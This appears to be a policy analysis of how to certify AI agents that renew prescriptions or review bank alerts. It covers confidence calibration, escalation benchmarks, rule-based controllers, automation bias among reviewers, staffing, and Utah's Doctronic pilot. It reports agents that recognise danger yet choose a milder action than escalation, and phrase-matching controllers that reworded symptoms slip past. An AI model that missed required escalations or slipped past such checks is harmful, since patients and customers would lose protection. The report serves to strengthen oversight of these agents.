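Prescription renewals are much easier than these programming tasks, so the gap is probably a different size for them, but other studies have also found overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues note that Barkan and colleagues found it in every model they tested in 2025. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rates, but concluded that it was still useful for ranking cases. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) found weaker support for ranking. On simulated customer-service work, the best fixed way of combining an agent's confidence scores reached an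 AUROC of only 0.53.

Better scores may come from checking the agent's work against something outside the model. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) rates each step of a simulated diagnosis against clinical guidelines, then uses past cases to turn the ratings into a probability that the diagnosis is right. With extra checks on uncertain cases, the method achieved an AUROC above 0.94 on hospital records for three diseases. Guidelines on when to check kidney function could support a similar score for renewals. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes training the agent itself by rewarding confidence that matches the task's final outcome. The assessor can test the score in the same way whichever method the vendor uses.

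### Cases that always go to a person

An agent should not make some decisions alone, even with a good confidence score. A patient who mentions fainting needs a doctor's attention, whether or not renewing the drug is right. A model can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer in an unfamiliar situation. Under mandatory escalation, the hospital or bank decides in advance which cases a person must see, regardless of the agent's confidence.

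| Trigger | Renewal agent | Alert agent |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Changing a dose or starting a new drug | Filing a report or freezing an account |
| A recorded fact | A drug outside the list, or a recent abnormal kidney result | A match with a sanctions list |
| Something in free text | A patient mentions fainting or a possible pregnancy | A note suggests that someone is forcing the customer to send money |

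The triggers in the first two rows are the easiest to enforce because ordinary software can read the tool call or database field and block the action, as Singapore's SAFR would do. The triggers in the last row depend on a person or system recognising what a sentence means, so no rule takes effect if the agent misses that meaning.

### Missed escalations in simulated healthcare work

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, published in October, tested how often agents recognise such cases. They wrote 40 short scenarios about updating records, finding evidence, answering patients' messages and directing calls to a nurse line. Each scenario had two versions with slightly different details, and each version had five variants:

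- In the clean variant, the information was complete and unambiguous.
- In the missing variant, a fact needed for the decision was absent.
- In the stale variant, an outdated summary appeared after the correct information.
- In the conflict variant, two sources disagreed, or a patient played down worrying findings.
- In the late-risk variant, a warning sign arrived after the request.

In each of 400 synthetic episodes, the agent had to answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate, and state its confidence. The group used 80 episodes to tune its methods and the other 320 to test them. Of the test episodes, 100 required escalation.

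The group tested five small open models with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters. In the main condition, the models' instructions included a checklist of warning signs and a statement that missed escalations do more harm than unnecessary ones. The group then added a controller, a set of simple rules that could override the model's choice.

| Model | Accuracy on clean cases | Escalations missed | Missed with controller | Needless escalations with controller |
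|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 32% | 24% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 46% | 16% | 17% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 97% | 16% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 90% | 16% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 48% | 12% | 17% |

Models that were accurate on clean cases did not always escalate when they should have. Qwen3-1.7B was right in 91 percent of clean cases but in none of the conflict cases. Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model, was right in 97 percent of clean cases, 78 percent of cases where sources conflicted, and 69 percent of cases where a fact was missing. Stale summaries had little effect on the Qwen models' accuracy.

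Several models described the danger but chose a milder action. In one episode, a patient asked for a refill of levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and then reported palpitations, tremor and weight loss, which can mean the dose is too high. Gemma-3-4B identified the symptoms in its explanation but asked for clarification when it should have escalated. Llama-3.2-3B asked for clarification in 70 percent of the cases that required escalation. A renewal agent that did this would leave a possibly urgent case waiting for the patient's reply.

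The checklist in the instructions reduced missed escalations for some models and increased them for one. Qwen3.5-9B missed 48 percent of required escalations without it and 32 percent with it, but Gemma-3-4B's miss rate rose from 36 percent to 48 percent. A certifier therefore cannot treat an instruction to be cautious as evidence that an agent is more cautious.

The models' stated confidence was a weak signal here too. It averaged between 83 and 95 percent across models and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.10 to 0.54, and the AUROC for detecting wrong decisions ranged from 0.48 to 0.77. The best confidence threshold found on the 80 development episodes left every model's decisions unchanged.

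The controller relied mostly on phrases in the text. It calculated a risk score

R = w_u(1 − c) + w_c C + w_m M + w_h H

where c is the model's stated confidence and C, M and H are each 1 if the text contains a listed phrase for a conflict, a missing fact or a dangerous symptom, and 0 otherwise. The weights w came from the development episodes. A high R forced escalation, and a moderate one turned an answer into a request for clarification. Leaving out the confidence term worked at least as well for every model.

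The controller improved all five models by the group's own measure, which counted a missed escalation as five times as bad as a needless one. The group chose that ratio before the tests and did not base it on data on patient harm. If both errors counted equally, two models would do slightly worse with the controller than without it. Some needless escalations had absurd causes, such as a rule that searched for "arm" followed by "numb" and found both inside "pharmacy, lot number".

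Zheng and colleagues then reworded the trigger phrases, writing 30 pairs such as "shortness of breath" and "dyspnea", or "not stated" and "unspecified". The rules detected every original phrase and none of the rewordings. The group chose rewordings that the rules would miss, and it tested only the phrase detectors without rerunning the models, so an agent might still have escalated some of these cases. Even so, a hospital could not rely on a controller that misses a common medical synonym. A language model that compared meanings recognised nine of the ten reworded symptoms, but only six of the conflicts and three of the missing facts.

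These results are a warning about how to test escalation, but they give little evidence of how often a current renewal agent would miss an escalation. One author wrote all the labels, and no clinician checked them. In 46 of the test episodes, the labels accepted more than one action, and excluding those episodes eliminated the controller's benefit for Qwen3.5-9B. The 320 test episodes come from only 32 scenarios, so they provide much less independent evidence than 320 separate scenarios would. The group tested no frontier model, and larger models may do considerably better.

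### A minimum that the model cannot lower

When the trigger for handover is a recorded fact, the hospital or bank does not have to rely on the model to recognise it. *Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) tested this with 166 synthetic profiles of new staff at a call-centre company. An LLM had to send each profile through standard checks, enhanced checks or human approval. Company policy required human approval for 43.

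Qwen2.5, a small open model, was right 74 percent of the time about whether a profile needed human approval, but it missed all 43 profiles that did. Since the other 123 of the 166 profiles needed no approval, a program that never asked for approval would score the same. Qwen2.5 did flag all 43 for enhanced checks, one level below human approval. Another small model, llama3.1, caught all 43 but unnecessarily sent ten other profiles to human approval. Neither model had seen the policy, so the test shows how badly a model can guess a company's rules, not that it would ignore rules it had been given.

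The researchers then added a rule outside the model:

final route = the stricter of (the model's choice, the minimum in the policy)

With this rule, both models sent all 43 profiles to human approval. This result follows from the design, as Pacella and colleagues stress, and does not mean the models became more accurate. It also depends on correct data and a correct policy. If a bank's sanctions field is blank because nobody ran the search, the rule will let the alert agent close the case.

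A rule can also work as intended but check the wrong thing. Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, built a test system around the rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The agent could answer a question or escalate it, and a supervising program blocked any answer that did not cite a rule. In a trial with 12 tasks and a simple program in place of an LLM, the supervisor raised the share of required escalations that took place from 0 to 67 percent. In two later trials with an LLM and eight tasks, the supervisor never intervened because the LLM cited a rule every time it answered. When the LLM failed to make a required escalation, it rarely reached a final answer that the supervisor could check.

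Those two later trials used the same model, tasks and settings. The untrained model escalated all the required cases in the first trial and half of them in the second. Extra training appeared to make escalation worse in the first and better in the second. Only about two of the eight tasks required escalation, so a single task could account for each change. The labels also came from Sarkar's own templates, with no compliance expert involved. A vendor's pilot of this size would be almost no evidence that its agent escalates reliably.

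A hospital can turn some of the renewal agent's free-text triggers into recorded facts by making the agent ask fixed questions before every renewal. A "yes" to "Have you fainted since your last prescription?" could then block the renewal automatically. Patients may still answer wrongly or mention something that no question covers, so the agent would also need to recognise danger in patients' own words.

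### What a certificate should require

A single accuracy figure can hide every missed escalation, as it did for Qwen2.5. A certificate should therefore report two rates:

missed escalation rate = required escalations the agent did not make / all cases that required escalation

needless escalation rate = unnecessary escalations / all cases that did not require escalation

The assessor should calculate the missed rate separately for each type of case, such as dangerous symptoms, conflicting records, late warnings and requests outside the operating domain. An average would hide the difference if an agent caught every sanctions match but overlooked most cases of coercion. To show that the missed rate is below 1 percent, the assessor needs 299 independent cases of each type, with no misses. Four types would take about 1,200 cases, far more than any of the three studies had.

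People who have not seen the trigger list should write the test cases or take them from real messages. The cases should include abbreviations, spelling mistakes, other languages that patients use, and negated statements such as "no chest pain". The assessor should then run the complete agent on them, because either the model or a phrase rule may catch a case that the other misses. At least two clinicians or financial-crime specialists should label each case independently, and the certificate should report how often they disagreed. Asking for clarification should count as a missed escalation when the case needed a person immediately.

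How much of this evidence an agent needs depends on its tier:

| Tier | What happens after a missed escalation | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| T2 | A person still sees the case, but without a warning | Missed and needless rates for each type of case, and a floor for recognising requests outside the domain |
| T3 | The agent may act, and nobody may look at the case | A maximum missed rate for each type, tested on unseen wording; selective risk on held-out local cases; proof that software blocks the actions and recorded facts that need a person |
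| T4 | The agent acts, and a person hears about it afterwards at best | The same evidence with stricter limits, no task in which safety depends on recognising danger in free text, and tests of the safe state |

These requirements are a proposal based on the evidence above. The T4 row would exclude the renewal agent for now, because patients report many dangers in their own words. An alert agent would have a better chance of qualifying if it handled only a narrow class of alerts and all its triggers came from recorded facts.

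The needless rate should also have a limit, because needless escalations take up reviewers' time. Suppose 2 percent of renewal requests require escalation and the agent catches all of them, but it also escalates 7 percent of the rest, the lowest needless rate with the controller in the healthcare benchmark. Out of 10,000 requests, doctors would receive 200 that require escalation and 686 that do not. More than three-quarters of the escalations would be false alarms, and a doctor who has dismissed several in a row may check the next one less carefully.

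## Whether human reviewers catch the agent's errors

Escalating a case prevents harm only if the person who receives it decides better than the agent would have. Reviewers often do, but in experiments they have also accepted many wrong recommendations. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

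A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning at 84.9 percent with the original advice and 73.3 percent with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 20).

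About 70 percent of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The scores appear to cover all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed cases was probably larger than the average loss. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

For a doctor, approving renewals is more like checking a draft. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained errors (PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design). According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors. Yet 75 percent considered the drafts safe.

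Citations can make an LLM's mistake more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them an LLM's answer with citations and let them revise their own. When the physician had been right and the LLM was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 65 percent of cases. Physicians did so in 23 of 25 cases where none of the citations seemed to support the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with persuasive citations may have been harder. Still, a renewal agent that quotes a guideline beside an unsafe proposal could be more dangerous than one that cites no source.

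Experience helps reviewers catch an AI's errors, but even very experienced reviewers can still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 percent to 46 percent among very experienced readers.

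All these experiments contained far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, so they give poor estimates of how many mistakes reviewers miss in daily work. The estimates could be too high or too low. Reviewers who keep finding mistakes may become suspicious, while someone who has approved 200 good renewals in a row may stop checking.

### Loan officers and biased recommendations

No comparable experiment appears to exist for analysts who review money-laundering alerts. In the nearest large study, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany to make lending and hiring decisions. The participants received recommendations from either an AI programmed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated.

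Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants followed the AI's advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. Their disagreements with the AI did not remove the discrimination. The fair AI did reduce gender bias, which human oversight of the biased AI had not done. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

The result may be too pessimistic for the alert agent. Discrimination shows up across many decisions and can be invisible in any single one. By contrast, an analyst can check a wrong transaction total against the account, but only if the bank shows the transactions as well as the agent's summary.

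### Where review helped

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians' accuracy across 736 decisions rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with the LLM. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes but abandoned 23 right answers.

Human review has also made AI output much safer. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. Omissions were harder to spot because reviewers have to notice what is missing. This matters for prescription renewals, where the fact that should stop the prescription is often the one missing from the agent's summary.

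In a trial of an image-reading system, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists resisted most of the AI's wrong advice. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those a pathologist changed a correct reading to a wrong one by adopting its error. The pathologists had the slide in front of them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. The mammogram study shows that having the image doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors, but a reviewer without the original evidence has little chance of catching any.

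In real consultations, doctors do not always copy what an LLM gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's summary and those of doctors who did not. However, the trial did not test whether the doctors would have noticed a mistake in the summary.

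A hospital should also test whether the agent does better with a reviewer than alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two randomised trials in which physicians did better with AI than without it, but did not necessarily do better than the AI alone. If reviewers don't improve the results on a certain kind of case, escalating those cases takes time and only appears to make them safer.

### Changing what the reviewer sees

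A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning system with 72 physicians who had AI training. As in the earlier trial in Pakistan, three of six recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small or substantial. It also depends on the light being right, because if all three LLMs share the agent's mistake, a green light would encourage the reviewer to accept it.

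Another option is to show reviewers the system's uncertainty. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 30 pharmacists compared photographs of filled bottles with the drug that should have been inside. The AI recognised pills from images and was not an LLM. Working alone, pharmacists rejected 81 percent of the wrong drugs. When the AI correctly warned them, they rejected 92 to 96 percent. When it wrongly approved the bottle, they caught 77 percent if it showed only its verdict and 83 percent if it also showed its uncertainty. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the difference is between 23 and 25 catches out of 30.

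Reviewers could also make their own decision before seeing the agent's proposal. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) reports that results on this approach conflict. In one study, physicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw the AI's advice after making their own first judgement. In another, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw it from the start, because those who had already decided rarely changed their minds. A standard should therefore leave the order open and require the hospital or bank to test its own review screen with its own reviewers.

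### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer who rarely makes decisions unaided may become worse at making them. The evidence for this is thinner than for automation bias. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a small interview study, found that most of the physicians did not fear losing their autonomy, although deskilling came up as a possible risk. It cites a review suggesting that reliance on AI could gradually reduce opportunities to practise diagnostic reasoning. None of this evidence measures how much skill people lose or how fast.

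Agents that act with more autonomy could cause reviewers to lose skill. If an agent closes every easy alert at a bank, new analysts won't learn what an ordinary alert looks like, but the bank will still expect them to judge the most unusual ones. A hospital or bank could measure the effect by having reviewers judge a sample of cases without the agent's proposal every few months and comparing their accuracy with earlier results. These cases would also give reviewers practice.

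### How many errors remain after review

Suppose an agent errs in 2 percent of cases, escalates 80 percent of its errors, and reviewers catch 60 percent of those. Out of 10,000 cases, 200 contain errors. The agent escalates 160 of them and acts on the other 40. Reviewers catch 96 of the 160 and miss 64. In total, 104 cases still end in error, or 1.04 percent. In general,

remaining error rate = p × (1 − e × r)

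where p is the agent's error rate, e the share of errors it escalates and r the share of those that reviewers catch.

| Errors the agent escalates | Errors reviewers catch | Cases in 10,000 that still end in error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 104 |
| 95% | 60% | 86 |
| 80% | 90% | 56 |
| 95% | 90% | 29 |

Better escalation achieves little while reviewers miss four errors in ten. To reduce the remaining rate to 1 in 1,000, e × r would have to be 95 percent, so the agent and the reviewers would each have to succeed about 97.5 percent of the time. The experiments above give little reason to expect reviewers to do that well. Pharmacists looking at photographs caught around 80 percent of errors, and physicians checking drafts caught a much smaller share. Reviewers might catch an even smaller share in escalated cases, since these are the ones that were difficult for the agent.

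The formula also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. Suppose the agent escalates 800 of the 10,000 cases, including the 160 errors, and was right in the other 640. If reviewers wrongly overturn 5 percent of those 640, they add 32 errors, and the total rises from 104 to 136. Many of the added errors would be milder, such as refusing a suitable renewal, so a certificate should report them separately.

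### Eighty hours of review a day

If a bank escalates 8 percent of 10,000 daily cases and each takes six minutes to review, the work takes 80 hours a day, compared with 1,000 hours to review every case. If an analyst can manage six hours of careful review in a shift, the bank needs 14 analysts every day, before allowing for holidays and illness.

With only ten analysts, the bank has 60 hours of review time a day. They can either spend four and a half minutes on each case or leave 200 cases unreviewed each day, so that 1,000 are waiting after five days. The agent's software will not show this as a failure, because the agent escalated every case it should have. Raising the confidence threshold to catch more errors makes the queue longer, so a bank must consider how many analysts it has when it sets the threshold.

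AI drafts can also create work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19 percent of the replies an AI had drafted. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that received no response, which gave staff more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), based on 146,000 conversations with patients, warns that errors in drafts can take up doctors' time. The six-minute figure should therefore be measured in the deployment and include the time spent correcting the agent.

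### Testing whether approval is real

The Agent Reliability Profile is unusual in treating human approval as something to test. Hsu and colleagues want evidence of how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them what the action will affect and its consequences. They also want a sample of the reviewed cases rechecked. If reviewers approve proposals reflexively, the agent moves from T2 to the freer T3, however it is configured.

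An alert agent designed for T2 might have no escalation rules, because its designers assumed that an analyst would read everything. If it were moved to T3, it would fail there and have to stop until the bank restored genuine review.

Logs alone can mislead in both directions. An analyst may rightly approve a simple case in 20 seconds, and a case that stayed open for ten minutes may have been waiting while the analyst took a phone call. Rejection rates are also hard to interpret without knowing the agent's error rate. If an agent errs in 2 percent of cases, a perfect reviewer rejects 2 percent and a reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors rejects 1.2 percent. In the European experiment, loan officers and recruiters departed from the advice in 45 percent of cases, which would look like diligent review in a log, but discrimination continued.

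Inserting deliberate errors tests more directly whether reviewers catch mistakes. The system occasionally shows the reviewer a proposal with a material error, and software blocks the action even if the reviewer approves it. For example, the alert agent could recommend closing a case with a large transfer missing from the total, or the renewal agent could propose twice the patient's usual dose. The catch rate, r in the formula above, is the share of these proposals that reviewers reject for the right reason.

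Estimating a team's catch rate to within five percentage points either way takes about 400 inserted errors. If the team catches 30 out of 50, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 74 percent. The inserted errors also have to resemble the agent's real ones, including omissions, since a reviewer who spots every doubled dose may still overlook a missing kidney result.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the thresholds in the field. They do not know which pattern in the logs separates careful from reflexive approval, or how the minimum should differ between kinds of work. They also leave open whether these tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. Until this is known, a good catch rate is stronger evidence that reviewers catch the errors the bank inserted than that they catch other errors.

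Their other concern is that employers could use the results to punish staff, so they call for labour protections. These are justified, because a reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors in the long run has about a one in six chance of catching four or fewer out of ten. A manager who disciplined people on such a record would often be punishing them for bad luck. Staff who feared this might also reject more good proposals or leave cases open longer to look careful, which would ruin the test. It would be better to tell reviewers that insertions happen, report results for the whole team, and change the workload or the screen before blaming individuals.

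### Staffing, response times and unanswered cases

A standard should require enough qualified reviewers for the busiest periods, based on the measured number of escalations and time per case. It should also limit the number of cases per reviewer per shift. When the queue reaches that limit, the agent should take on fewer cases. Otherwise the reviewers will have to hurry, and the catch rate in the certificate will no longer apply.

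Response times should depend on the danger. A patient who reports palpitations needs an answer within minutes, while a routine question about a renewal can wait as long as the patient still has tablets. The certificate should state the share of escalations that a person handled in time and the longest wait, because an average can look acceptable even if one patient waited all weekend. For T3, Hsu and colleagues would measure the time until someone acknowledges the case, the time until that person is in competent control, and anything the agent does in between. The second time matters more because an analyst can click "accept" on an alert without understanding it.

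Finally, the standard should say what happens when nobody answers. Silence must never count as approval. After a set time, the case should go to a named second person, and then to a fallback that the hospital or bank chose in advance:

| | If nobody answers in time | What the agent must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal agent, urgent symptoms | It has already told the patient to seek emergency care, without waiting for a reply | Keep asking the patient questions |
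| Renewal agent, no urgent symptoms | It tells the patient whom to call; for drugs that are dangerous to stop, a pharmacist or duty doctor decides on a short supply | Renew the full prescription, or let the request lapse |
| Alert agent | The alert stays open and moves to a senior analyst | Close the alert because the deadline has passed |

These fallbacks are proposals, and clinicians would have to settle the details for each drug, because leaving a patient without medicine can be as harmful as renewing the wrong one. An assessor can test the fallbacks with little effort by sending escalations at night, at weekends and while the usual reviewer is away, then recording who answers and when. If nobody answers and the fallback also fails, the agent should not run at those hours.

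## Trials and supervised operation with real patients and customers

Tests with planted errors and simulated patients can show that an agent is unsafe, but only real use shows how it affects patients and customers. Hospitals and banks can introduce an agent in stages, removing some protection at each one. Nearly all the clinical evidence so far is about systems that advise a clinician. Utah's renewal pilot is the best-documented plan to go beyond advice, but physicians were still approving every renewal seven months after it began.

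### From silent running to a randomised comparison

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the agent receives real cases and records what it would have done, while staff handle the cases as usual. Under full review, a person sees each of the agent's proposals and decides what to do. Under sampled review, the agent acts and a person checks some of its decisions afterwards. A randomised comparison assigns the agent to patients, clinicians or cases at random, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

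| Stage | Who decides | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Staff, without seeing the agent's output | Errors on real records, broken connections, disagreements with staff | The agent's effect on staff, patients and customers |
| Full review | A person who sees the proposal | How often reviewers change a proposal, and how long they take | What happens when nobody checks |
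| Sampled review | The agent | Errors in decisions the agent made alone | Most individual errors, because they fall outside the sample |
| Randomised comparison | Depends on the design | Whether results are better or worse than under current practice | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

Silent running suits the alert agent because it can read the same files as the analyst without anyone noticing. Suppose the two agree to close 9,000 of 10,000 alerts and disagree on 600. Experts can examine all 600 to see which was right. The bank must also check some of the 9,000, because the agent and the analyst may have missed the same launderers. If experts recheck 300 of these at random and find no mistakes, up to 1 percent of the 9,000, or 90 alerts, could still be wrong.

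The renewal agent is harder to run silently because it has to question patients. If a patient tells it about chest pain, someone has to respond, and the test is no longer silent. A hospital could run the agent on past requests, but this would leave out the conversation, where much of the risk lies. Full review is therefore the first realistic test of the whole renewal agent.

### Clinical studies in which the system advised

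Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checks a clinician's decisions during the visit and warns of possible errors (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Two randomised trials tested narrower tasks. One, mentioned earlier, tested a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. The other, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), tested two products that listen to a consultation and draft the notes.

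| Study | Sample | Comparison | Main result | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penda Health | 39,849 visits at 15 clinics | Clinicians with and without the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Warned the clinician |
| Chatbot before a specialist visit | 2,069 patients | Patients with and without the chatbot | Consultations about 29% shorter | Interviewed the patient and wrote a summary |
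| Note-writing software | 238 physicians | Two products and usual practice | One product cut writing time by about 10%; the other had no clear effect | Drafted notes |

The Penda study is the most relevant to safety because independent physicians looked for errors in a sample of the records. They could judge only what clinicians had written down, so better notes may explain part of the improvement they found. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better. Staff at OpenAI, which makes the model, helped run the study.

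In all three studies, a clinician remained in charge of care. The results can support using such systems at T2, where a person approves every material action, but the studies did not test what happens when an agent issues a prescription itself. A warning tool can also help even if it misses many errors, because the clinician would have made those errors anyway, whereas an agent that acts alone introduces errors of its own.

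### Practitioners describe "tightly bounded assistance"

The studies fit what people in the field say. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025. Nearly all said that current systems need continuing human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One interviewee called the systems "0% autonomous". The team concludes that agentic AI in healthcare is about "tightly bounded assistance" more than independent action.

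The interviewees saw the most success in clinical notes, billing, scheduling and requests for insurers' approval, where mistakes seemed less likely to hurt a patient. One described an assistant for programming brain implants that cut a clinician's work from fifteen minutes per patient to five. The clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. But the head of a start-up warned that unreviewed errors in patients' permanent records would eventually harm some patients severely.

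The interviewees also doubted that anyone knew what to measure. Without agreed measures, the start-up's head gives each new version to a small group of physicians and asks for feedback. Their feedback can reveal an awkward screen or an obvious mistake, but a small group of enthusiastic users will rarely encounter an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

Twenty interviews show how these people understand their field but can't establish how common autonomous systems are. The researchers recruited some participants through others who may have held similar views. The interviews also ended before Utah announced its pilot. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey that concentrates on medical imaging, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly found no system that fully reached their highest level, where an agent carries out a whole clinical process with minimal oversight.

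### What Utah and Doctronic agreed

The parties signed the pilot's contract in October 2025, and the state announced it in January. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how a renewal should work:

1. The patient proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
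2. The agent matches the name and drug, then checks Surescripts, a prescription network, for a more recent prescription. A different dose or schedule sends the case to a physician licensed in Utah.
3. The agent asks about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. If it finds the renewal appropriate under clinical guidelines, it sends the prescription to the pharmacy, after a physician's approval in the first phase.

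The agent must also escalate cases that are complex, contain conflicting information or suggest complications from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time. Patients need to see a clinician after a limited number of refills.

The permitted drugs range from vitamin D and allergy tablets to antidepressants, contraceptive pills, diabetes drugs and blood thinners. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says the pilot excludes pain management drugs, but the list in the agreement includes ibuprofen, naproxen and a headache medicine that contains a barbiturate. A patient or assessor who relied on the news report could misunderstand what the agent may renew.

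The agreement confirms the schedule that the Freeman Spogli Institute described, with review before issue for the first 250 patients and after issue for the next 1,000. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Doctronic must measure, among other things, how often physicians agree with the agent, but the agreement specifies no rate required to enter the next phase. Nolla Health's later agreement is stricter on this point because it requires 95 percent.

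Doctronic reports to the state every month and must disclose complaints and any harm it learns of from a renewal. This requirement is weaker than following up every patient, because someone who develops kidney trouble two months after a renewal may tell their own doctor but not Doctronic.

### The medical board asks Utah to stop

The Utah Medical Board learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. Their central argument, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, was that a renewal requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making" to adjust doses and detect side effects.

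The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every decision. It invites the board to examine the data and points out that the state can change or cancel the pilot at any time. This is a good answer for the first phase, but it does not address the board's objection to the later phases, in which patients may take a drug before any physician has looked at the request.

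Other critics worry more about what happens after the pilot. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures someone, according to TechTarget. She also warns that vendors may substantially change a system after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, said that using AI without a physician's input poses serious risks, Becker's Hospital Review reports.

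Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, has called its AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor". Doctronic bases its proposal on its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases. Urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term drugs. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81 percent of those cases, so the study may have counted fairly different plans as a match.

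### Results after five months

Utah's early reports were reassuring but limited. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. When physicians disagreed with the agent, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

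In May, the state published figures for the first five months. The agent proposed renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9 percent. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare.

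The 97 percent figure is biased in the agent's favor. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Some of the renewals that the first physician approved may have been wrong. Physicians who see a proposal before judging a case may also lean towards it, as the experiments on reliance found.

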